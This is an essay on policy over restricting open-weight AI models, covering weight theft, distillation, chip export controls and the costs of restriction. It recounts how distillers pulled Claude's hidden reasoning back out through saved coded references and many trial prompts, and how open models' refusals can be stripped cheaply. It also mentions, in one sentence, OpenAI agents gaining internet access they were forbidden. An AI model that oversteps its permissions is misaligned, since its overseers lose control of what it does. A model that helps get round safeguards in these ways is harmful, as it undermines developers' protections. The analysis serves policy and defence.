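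| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users, eight layers |

The number of layers matters because an attacker has to get through all of them. If each fails 30% of the time, independently of the others, two layers fail together 9% of the time, four layers 0.8%, and eight layers about once in 15,000 attempts. Real layers are less independent, because an administrator who turns against the company may hold the keys to several, and an attacker who finds a forgotten second copy of the weights bypasses them all.

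In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The first version of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came out in 2026. Companies do not say publicly which level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If this is roughly right, most of them could not reliably keep out a foreign intelligence agency that badly wanted their weights. However, this is one person's estimate, and RAND's experts disagreed about how much protection a company needs. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

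RAND knew of one leak of a leading model, or arguably two. That small number is not very reassuring, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. A model with 744 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 744 gigabytes. A thief can sometimes halve that by rounding each parameter to fit in half a byte, though this somewhat reduces the model's quality.

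| Speed at which data can leave | 744 gigabytes | 372 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 1.7 hours | 50 minutes |
| 1,000 gigabytes a day | 18 hours | 9 hours |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 74 days | 37 days |

A cap of 10 gigabytes a day gives the company time to notice the theft, though it does not prevent it. If monitoring has a 5% chance each day of catching the transfer, the chance of catching it over 74 days is 1 − 0.95⁷⁴, or about 98%, and over 37 days it is 85%. At a gigabit a second, the thief would finish before the first daily check. Somebody also has to act on the warning. OpenAI took about seven weeks to understand what was going on after its staff first noticed their agents' forbidden internet access. In that time, a thief limited to 10 gigabytes a day could take about two-thirds of the file.

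A cap on outgoing data is hard to keep low because the same connection carries the model's answers to paying customers. At about four bytes per token, 10 gigabytes hold 2.5 billion tokens. A service that sends 5,000 tokens a day to each of 50 million users needs 1,000 gigabytes a day, and a cap that high would let someone copy out the weights in 18 hours. The company could divide its servers into 100 groups with a small cap on each, but it would then have 100 copies of the weights to guard, and a thief with access to many groups could take a different piece from each. Caps also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive. RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps, with some calling them extremely useful and only a minor inconvenience, and others saying they would not work and would badly harm legitimate use.

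A thief who steals weights also gets only one model, without its successors, and needs a lot of chips to run it for many users. A rival that wants to keep up over several years may gain more from knowing how the company trains its models. A later RAND report points out that this knowledge is harder to protect than weights, because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and can leak in a conversation.

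### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation requires no break-in. A company sends a closed model a large number of requests, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If x is a request and y₁, y₂, … are the pieces of the answer, training reduces

error = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the student model gives to each piece. This is the same kind of error that developers reduce in pre-training, except that a stronger model has written the text, and the student's developer can choose requests that cover whatever the student does badly.

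The steps used to solve a hard problem teach a student model much more than the answer alone, because the student can learn the method and apply it elsewhere. Developers of closed models therefore hide or summarise their models' reasoning, and distillers try to recover it.

Through distillation, a student model learns the teacher model's ways of reasoning, writing code and using tools, but it does not receive the weights or any knowledge that the requests do not cover. If the closed developer blocks a subject, the student has few answers on it to learn from. The student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards either, which Anthropic raises as a concern in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). But Anthropic also calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, which laboratories apply to their own models to make cheaper versions.

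In that February post, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, its family of models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

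In June Anthropic told members of Congress that operators linked to Alibaba had made another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic accused seven companies and gave totals for five. The last column below is a rough average because Anthropic observed each company for a different length of time.

| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
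|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought saved conversations from data vendors. MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect the data that passed through it.

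The report also describes how distillers extracted Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude returned a coded reference to its reasoning so that it could continue that reasoning later in the same conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new conversation and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. Another laboratory sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. Most failed, and the laboratory then used the tricks that worked on a large scale.

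Some of the conduct involved forwarding users' requests to Claude rather than distilling it. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks probably had ties to the PLA, asked whether a person under surveillance was behaving abnormally and supplied footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a system for a Chinese police force. So the kind of user that restriction is meant to exclude apparently used a closed American model for surveillance without needing its weights.

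### Can closed developers stop it?

Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, blocks requests that seem designed for extraction, and demands proof of identity from suspicious customers. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full. Since Fable 5.1, new API customers also cannot rewrite earlier parts of a conversation, which was a common way to make Claude reveal the rest of its reasoning.

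The best evidence that such measures work comes from Zhipu, which tried to learn hacking skills from Fable before it released GLM-5.3. Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the attempt, and Zhipu gave up and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to the leading model of another American company, because its employees judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. Anthropic's protection of Fable did not keep the skill from Zhipu, since a distiller can go to whichever good model is least protected.

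Bans have a similar weakness. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the requests soon came through another pool. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, explains that these pools belong to a much larger grey market, which also serves Chinese students, professors and programmers. Its sellers forge identity documents and recruit people in poor countries to pass checks in person. Access can cost 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because sellers exploit free trial credits and sell records of their customers' conversations to model makers. Uren thinks the American government's efforts to disrupt such a profitable trade will have little effect. Punishing particular companies might deter them more, but in June the administration, not wanting to raise tensions with Beijing, dropped a plan to put over 100 Chinese companies,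 including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

Anthropic wrote in February that these laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on what they take from American models. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee went further. They found that much of China's apparent progress depends on extraction, and added that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. In September, the National Security Agency and two other American agencies also accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation.

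China's Ministry of Commerce called these allegations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba had not responded to the June accusation when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, the former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who said that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Both articles appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper. The technique is common, as the ministry says, but that does not answer the charge that companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

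The number of exchanges is not enough to determine how much they contributed. The five companies' totals add up to about 190 million. At an illustrative 3,000 tokens per exchange, that is 570 billion tokens across all five, or about 2% of the 30 trillion that one company might use in a single pre-training run. Some of the exchanges were not training material. Alibaba, for instance, also used Claude to help build its own research software. But post-training uses far less data than pre-training and can change a model a great deal. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distillation produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

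Kimi K3 was strong at general work but weak at exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this is because Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests, which would leave few such answers to learn from. The pattern fits the distillation accusations, but it would also fit a company that had put little effort into hacking. The Decoder's explanation is also in tension with another of Anthropic's claims, that general reasoning learned through distillation brings dangerous cyber skills even when the exchanges contain little about hacking.

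The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot more specifically of training K3 on Fable's answers. Anthropic's evidence gives this only limited support. Its full September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), mentions just one distillation case involving Fable- or Mythos-class models, and most of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus.

Distillation probably matters most in cases like GLM-5.3, whose gains all came from post-training. Even there, Zhipu's researchers built their own hacking exercises from public lists of software flaws before asking an American model to solve them. A company needs a good base model and capable engineers to use stolen answers, and distillation supplies neither. Distillation seems to have shortened the lag, but nobody outside these companies can say by how many months. If it is the main reason the lag is short, the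 lag should grow as American developers better protect their models' reasoning.

### Why chips are a better bottleneck

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still help after a developer has published the weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate because, while files are easy to copy, making another advanced chip takes one of the world's most sophisticated factories, and each chip can be in only one place at a time.

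A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. With 50 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, C is 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and spends 40% of its time on useful work. Then 10,000 chips finish in 26 days, but 1,000 chips need almost nine months, by which time the competition has moved on. A laboratory also needs chips for the experiments that come before the main run, for post-training and for serving its customers.

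Chip controls also limit the other routes. A state that steals a model needs chips to run it at scale, and Anthropic points out that a company needs chips to train on millions of answers harvested from another model. The controls do much less to prevent repression, which does not require a frontier model.

### The rules after November 2026

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and in 2026 it both loosened and tightened the rules. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), began judging licence applications to sell certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a seller may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to American customers for use in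 the United States. The buyer must also check its own customers to prevent banned organisations from using the chips remotely.

A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that Chinese companies could legally rent time on Nvidia processors in data centres outside China. In June the US Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere outside the United States to a company headquartered in China, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports. That requirement did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in data centres owned by others.

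A rule that took effect on 19 November covers many of them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), sellers now need a licence for chips they know a data centre will use to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Sellers also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips might end up in China, though many American-owned projects there are exempt.

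"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance at one data centre or at several linked ones. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 of them. At the speed assumed above, 760 chips would take over 11 months to train the example model, so the limit is low enough to obstruct a large training run in one place. It may be less effective against smaller jobs, such as answering customers' questions, which a company can spread over many unconnected data centres.

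The November rule also removed the export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in a January 2025 rule. The Trump administration announced four months after the January rule that it would not enforce it. For now, American export law concentrates on chips, apart from special orders such as the one that took Fable and Mythos offline in June.

### Smuggling and Chinese production

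Smugglers can get around these rules, but nobody knows how many chips they move. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. Such a wide range suggests that the evidence is poor. The evidence on specific cases is also limited. Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's export-controlled GB300 chips, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are still examining whether officials mishandled an investigation in Singapore into the diversion of chips.

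Legal sales could matter more than smuggling. If American customers bought a million units of a chip that qualifies under the January policy, sellers could ask to ship up to 500,000 to China, more than three times the think tank's central estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. Officials can still refuse, but a change in policy could easily outweigh years of work against smugglers.

China also makes its own chips, mainly Huawei's. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Output has presumably grown since then, and Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and the fast memory that AI chips need is also under export control. Chinese designers can get around the lack of machines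 by hiring a foreign factory. The November rule makes this harder by giving these factories fewer ways to show that a designer's chip is not meant for a data centre.

Chinese laboratories have come within months of the frontier despite four years of controls. Critics see this as a failure of the controls, while Anthropic replies that the laboratories caught up partly by distillation. Neither side can observe how good Chinese models would be with unlimited chips. But the chip shortage does seem to hurt. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese startups find it hard to serve their users and train their next models at the same time.

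### Why Beijing lets its companies publish

That shortage is also one reason Chinese companies publish their weights, since people who download a model run it on their own chips. Webster lists other advantages. DeepSeek's success brought attention that helps startups find investors and staff. Foreign users of Qwen may go on to buy Alibaba's cloud services. Cheap, capable models also undercut American companies that charge high prices for closed ones, which may appeal to the Chinese government, since it resents American chip controls.

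The Chinese government could stop these releases, so Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, but he does not think the policy is settled. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", which many people took as an endorsement of open weights. The phrase goes back to a 2017 plan, written before modern language models existed, and in the same speech Xi also called for security, controllability and better protection against loss of control.

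Webster doubts that the Communist Party will ban open weights because dissidents might use them, as Western commentators often expect. Chinese platforms check their users' identities and monitor what they post, so even a dissident with a brilliant model would have trouble reaching many people unnoticed. The best models also need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change officials' minds. In Shen's *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (2026), Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, similarly predicts that as Chinese models approach the abilities of Mythos, Beijing may decide, as Washington did, that they are too dangerous to release.

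Beijing might also restrict its models for commercial or strategic reasons. It has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced ones, which would make sense once foreign customers depend on them.

### The quickest route sets the delay

A rival needs only one route to a model's capabilities, so the value of withholding the model depends on the fastest one. Suppose, for illustration, that China would need eight months to match a new American model through its own research, or five months with distillation, and that its spies have a 20% chance of stealing the weights after one month.

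| Defence | Average delay |
|---|---|
| None; the developer publishes the weights | 0 months |
| Withholding alone | 4.2 months |
| Withholding and perfect security against theft | 5 months |
| Withholding and an end to distillation | 6.6 months |
| Withholding, and chip controls that stretch independent research to 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Withholding, perfect security and an end to distillation | 8 months |
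| All of these | 12 months |

Chip controls make no difference in the fifth row because distillation is still quicker. This may understate their effect a little, since they probably slow distillation as well. But the table shows why the measures are much more effective together than separately, and why a government that withholds weights while leaving the other routes open should expect to gain only a few months.

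These delays apply only to American models that are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Withholding a model no better than GLM-5.3 would keep no capability from the PLA, which can use GLM-5.3.

If Beijing did stop its companies from publishing weights, criminals would lose a source of powerful models, which would help limit misuse. But the rivalry between states would become harder to judge. American and British institutes have been able to test Chinese models closely because anyone could download them. They could not do the same with unpublished models, so officials in Washington would have to decide whether an American model was still worth withholding without knowing whether China already had one as good.

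## Counting what restriction costs

By most estimates so far, withholding weights delays criminals and rival states by some months. It also harms others, including companies that want cheaper models, hospitals that want private ones, countries that cannot train their own, and citizens who may one day need protection from whoever controls the best AI. How much it harms them depends on whether a government restricts open-weight models in general or only a few dangerous ones.

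### Power in a few hands

AI models can write, program, plan, persuade and conduct surveillance, so whoever controls the best ones has influence far beyond one industry. If only three or four companies can run such models, their executives decide who may use the models and for what. A government that can give those companies orders shares this power. The July industry letter treats concentration mainly as a threat to competition and reliability, but the political danger is more serious.

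Amodei's point that AI could free dictators from needing willing helpers applies just as well to an elected president, or to a chief executive with sole use of a model much better than anyone else's. Such a person would have to win over or deceive only the few employees who could see what the model was doing.

Two American decisions in 2026 show how much pressure a government can put on a closed developer. The US government used an export order to take Fable and Mythos offline, and the Pentagon classified Anthropic as a supply chain risk in defence contracts. In March, a federal judge blocked a wider ban on government use of Anthropic's models, and other agencies kept working with the company. Neither decision was an attempt to seize power, and the ruling shows that courts can limit such pressure. A government has much less leverage over a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

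Last year's open-weight model would help protect people from someone who controls this year's closed one, because many tasks don't need the best model, only a good one. A newspaper could use it to search leaked documents, and an opposition party could use it to write software, without asking a company's permission.

In a direct contest, such as an attack on the newspaper's computers, the gap between the two sides matters more. In CAISI's tests, a model eight months behind the frontier was far less likely to solve a given task, and the same delay would be a larger disadvantage if AI sped up research. An older open-weight model would therefore be least useful as a check when one group was pulling rapidly ahead, which is when people would most need a check.

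Publishing the weights also leaves access to chips unequal. Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators and a university has 64, the smallest cluster Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. The university can run one copy of the model and the company can run more than 1,500. Published weights are available to local tyrants as well as their opponents, which can make abuse easier in countries that could never have built a good model themselves.

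Other measures more directly constrain whoever holds the newest model: competition among several developers, audits of models that companies use only internally, protection for employees who report wrongdoing, and laws that bind the state's own use of AI. The fear that those who control a model will abuse it is a good reason to want these measures and to oppose any arrangement that leaves the public with no capable models of its own, but it is a weaker reason to publish the most powerful model as soon as it exists.

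### What the price gap measures

Claude Opus 4.8 costs about 89 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash ($25 versus $0.28 per million tokens of output), according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*, but Opus is a flagship and Flash is a budget model. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models, estimates that Chinese open-weight models typically cost 60% to 90% less than the flagships of Anthropic and OpenAI.

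A lower price per token may not save money if the cheaper model needs more tokens or more attempts, so it is better to compare the cost of the same finished work. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 cost 60% less than Opus 4.6 on tasks that both models always solved, and V4 Pro cost 98% less than Opus 4.5 on the same basis. These tasks may not be typical of office work, but the results suggest that the savings are real.

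Open weights lower prices because any provider with enough chips can sell access to the same model, which pushes the price towards the cost of running it. The developer may earn little from those sales and still has to pay for training. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee report that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Chinese taxpayers and investors are therefore paying for part of the saving, which could end without any American restriction. Moonshot's licence for K3, which makes large sellers negotiate terms, may be an early sign of this.

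A ban on open weights would immediately end the savings, and closed developers would presumably feel less pressure to cut prices. According to Dille, the Business Software Alliance told lawmakers in December that all kinds of industries benefit from lower AI costs. If the restriction covered only the newest and most dangerous models, customers who just need a good model could avoid most of this loss.

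### Do safety rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Critics accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that would shut out its competitors. Amodei denies this, but rules could have that effect even if the people who proposed them didn't intend it.

A rule could favour large companies by imposing fixed costs. A mandatory $5 million safety test would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million model and 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. The statement on Anthropic's website addresses this objection by limiting tests to sufficiently capable models. Amodei also welcomes industry proposals to completely exempt less capable models, such as those built by startups and universities. Most small developers would then have no testing costs.

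Even if small developers are exempt, closed companies would have an advantage under the same test. A closed developer whose model is found dangerous can add filters, check its customers and watch for abuse, then retake the test. An open-weight developer cannot rely on any of these safeguards, so a rule that never mentions openness could still block its model and approve an equally capable closed one. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones at home and give other countries the lead in open models.

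Whether this is unfair depends on the evidence about safeguards. If anyone can remove a published model's refusals cheaply, the two models pose different risks, and a good test would account for the difference. But a regulator could set the threshold too low, or demand proof that no open-weight developer could give. Either would protect incumbents, even if the regulator didn't intend it. Bans on distillation deserve the same scrutiny, since they protect closed developers' revenue more directly than safety tests do.

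The accusation fits a ban on Chinese models best, because a ban would remove the cheapest competition but criminals could still download the weights. Amodei opposes such a ban, which is evidence against the simplest version of the accusation.

### Models that nobody else can change

A hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' records has to protect the records and know how the model behaves. If it runs open weights on its own computers, the records need not leave the building. It can test one version thoroughly and keep using it for years. The supplier of a hosted model may change or retire it, and the hospital then has to repeat its tests. Banks, courts and defence ministries have similar needs.

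The supplier may also have to withdraw the model suddenly. Fable and Mythos were unavailable for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026. A service that is down for 20 days in a year is available about 94.5% of the time. A common target for important computer systems is 99.9%, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year.

Lawfare reports that the day after Washington imposed the controls, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as a model any company could run without regard to borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised one with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare describes all three announcements as responses to the American decision, but the decision can have affected only their timing and marketing, because a model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day to train.

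A closed developer can meet some of these needs without publishing its weights. It can promise to keep an old version available, or install the model on a customer's premises in hardware that prevents copying. Neither arrangement would help if a government ordered the developer to stop, and a small hospital or a foreign ministry may not be able to negotiate one.

However, an organisation that values stability usually does not want the newest model. The hospital that spent six months testing a model will still be using it after newer ones come out. A ban on all open weights would take away the hospital's main means of independence, but a rule restricting only the most dangerous new models would barely affect it. Some cyber defenders are an exception, since they may face attackers with the latest tools.

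### Countries that depend on someone else's weights

Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so they must either pay for American services or download weights, which are now mostly Chinese. In June, experts told Axios that erratic American export decisions made it harder to persuade other countries to rely on American AI (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026).

Badly designed controls can push countries the same way. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule covered the weights of advanced models trained on American-controlled hardware, unless the developer published them. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, published by the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pointed out that this exemption gave countries in the rule's middle tier a reason to build on open models as an "escape hatch".

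Beijing has since shown these countries that access to Chinese weights is not guaranteed either. In July its commerce ministry discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, including a possible ban on public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank that estimated chip smuggling. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers foreign deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not API access.

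Under these draft rules, foreigners could keep using Chinese models on Chinese companies' terms, while Beijing would control the downloads that let them use the models without those companies. The draft is not a general ban. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad.

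Vivek Chilukuri, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, October 2026), sees the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights and considers what it means for countries that want control over their own AI. Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), thinks a cut-off could hurt foreign startups and research institutions even more than the Chinese AI industry. Fedasiuk, in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* (2026), expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable.

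Export rules cannot delete copies already abroad, so a country that has downloaded GLM-5.3 will still have it if Beijing stops further releases. That country will be much better off than one whose API access ends overnight, but it will miss the next model, and that loss will grow as the old one falls behind. It may also depend on China in other ways. An essay in Lawfare compares open weights with the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies supplied to poorer countries, because a model is useless without chips, data centres and people who can run them. Ethiopia took years to regain some bargaining power over its network, and it needed a second supplier, which was also Chinese.

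An American ban on publishing weights would remove one of these countries' few alternatives just as the other supplier is tightening its rules. A ban on only the most capable models would still leave them older American weights, if American companies chose to publish any.

### What happens if only China publishes

The American share of the open-weight market is already small, even though American law allows companies to publish their weights. Chinese models took the top three places on OpenRouter in October 2026 by amount of text processed, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* put their share of the tokens used by American businesses there at 60%. But OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately independent developers and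 small startups, so the Chinese share among large companies is probably lower.

Downloads show a similar pattern. Using data published by Hugging Face, Zhang (2026) reports in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* that Alibaba's Qwen models had over 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. These figures exaggerate the number of users, because one company's servers may download the same file many times, but that applies to all three developers' models. Repeat downloads could explain Qwen's sevenfold lead over Google only if Qwen's users downloaded the same files far more often than Google's did.

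The House committees' report of 20 November, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, adds details from three American companies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises them:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on the computers of American providers. An assistant handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
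- Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on one from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.
- DoorDash had put 25 Chinese model families to use, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 in computing and running costs.

The committees compare this with the spread of cheap equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later spent $5 billion on replacing. DoorDash's answers do not fit the comparison very well. The company said that replacing a Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or had paid one. Ending this kind of dependence would take some work, but so far it looks much easier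 than replacing the foreign hardware in a telephone network.

There are also security risks, which depend on the model and the job. Researchers cited by the committees found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This would matter a great deal in a power station's software but very little in a summary of a lost-luggage complaint. A customer can test for known faults but may miss one that appears only in unusual circumstances. If a supplier hides where its model came from, as happened with Composer 2, the customer may not know to test for such faults.

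*China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), a CSIS analysis, warns that America's attempt to lead through frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper and more open alternative. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, expects companies to keep choosing the lower initial price over security. If Williams and Montgomery are right, telling companies to avoid Chinese models will achieve little until an American model is about as good and as cheap. The highest-ranked American open-weight model was tenth in a recent ranking the committees examined, behind six Chinese ones.

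The committees want the government to support American open-weight models and give their developers access to federal computing power. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes an advance market commitment, in which the government promises to pay, only on delivery, for models that meet set standards of performance and safety. He estimates that this would cost tens of billions of dollars. He also suggests that developers of closed models sell open-weight developers the right to distil those models.

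Hedlin argues from safety as well as market share. He fears that if Americans stop releasing open-weight models, more dangerous Chinese ones will take their place, and he hopes American developers could spread better safeguards through their own releases. Those safeguards would help honest users but do little to stop criminals, who can choose the least protected model or strip the safeguards from a better one. The House report estimates that someone could cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for $4,400. An American model would need safeguards much harder to remove than those on Z.ai's model, and criminals could still use the Chinese models.

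His diplomatic argument is stronger. If the United States proposed limits on open-weight models but had none strong enough for the limits to affect, China could reasonably suspect a plan to cripple its industry. If both countries published strong models, both would have something to give up.

None of this requires an American company to publish its best model. The leading Chinese open-weight models trail the closed frontier by months, so an American model could match them and still be well behind Mythos 5.2. China may also be moving towards restricting its most capable models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. If Beijing adopts this system, American companies will lose fewer customers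 by withholding their best models.

### Preparing for wide access instead

Some opponents of restriction accept that open-weight models are dangerous but think governments should spend their effort on surviving the danger. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at Georgetown University, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that limits on access to a given ability cannot last because reaching it keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a model costs $500 million to build today and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds every year. After t years the cost is

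$500 million / 3ᵗ

which is $56 million after two years, about $2 million after five and less than $250,000 after seven. A government could watch the few companies able to spend $500 million. To stop everyone with $250,000, it would have to monitor ordinary businesses and universities, and Toner thinks that would be both unrealistic and authoritarian.

She proposes using the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in a leading model and when it spreads to everyone. Leading developers would report what their models can do, and society would use the remaining months or years to prepare.

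Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They also think a model is a poor place to stop misuse, because a request often doesn't show what it is for. A fraudulent email and an honest sales email may contain the same words. The defence has to come later, from spam filters, banks that question strange payments or employees who telephone to check. If a few approved companies supplied everyone with AI, a single failure or theft could affect the whole economy.

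The policy puts the burden on people who did not build the models. Somebody has to pay for better hospital software, DNA screening and sewage testing, and each defence has to be ready before the buffer runs out. The times below are illustrative, with a buffer of five months:

| Defence | Time needed | Time without protection |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a web browser that updates itself | 1 month | None |
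| Teach a bank's staff to check code with AI | 6 months | 1 month |
| Pass and enforce a law on DNA screening | 18 months | 13 months |
| Replace a factory's old control computers | 5 years | 4 years and 7 months |

The table assumes that defenders start work on the first day, which they rarely do. Resilience is therefore a convincing answer to fraud and many cyberattacks, because each one does limited damage and victims can learn from it. It is much less convincing for an engineered epidemic, because a society may not get the chance to learn from a first failure that kills millions. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that DNA screening and disease surveillance are worth having whatever happens to AI, which is true, but no government has finished building them.

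Toner's buffer also depends on developers withholding their best models for a time. If every company published its best model on the day it finished training, defenders and criminals would get a dangerous ability at the same time, and there would be no buffer. So her argument weighs against trying to contain an ability forever, but it supports a temporary delay, as long as defenders use the time. *Beyond the Binary* takes this approach, combining tiered release with spending on preparedness.

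R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access to one provider controls an ability or only determines who gets it easily. After five months, it may well only determine who gets it easily. But making the ability harder to get is still useful if it gives the browser's makers their month.

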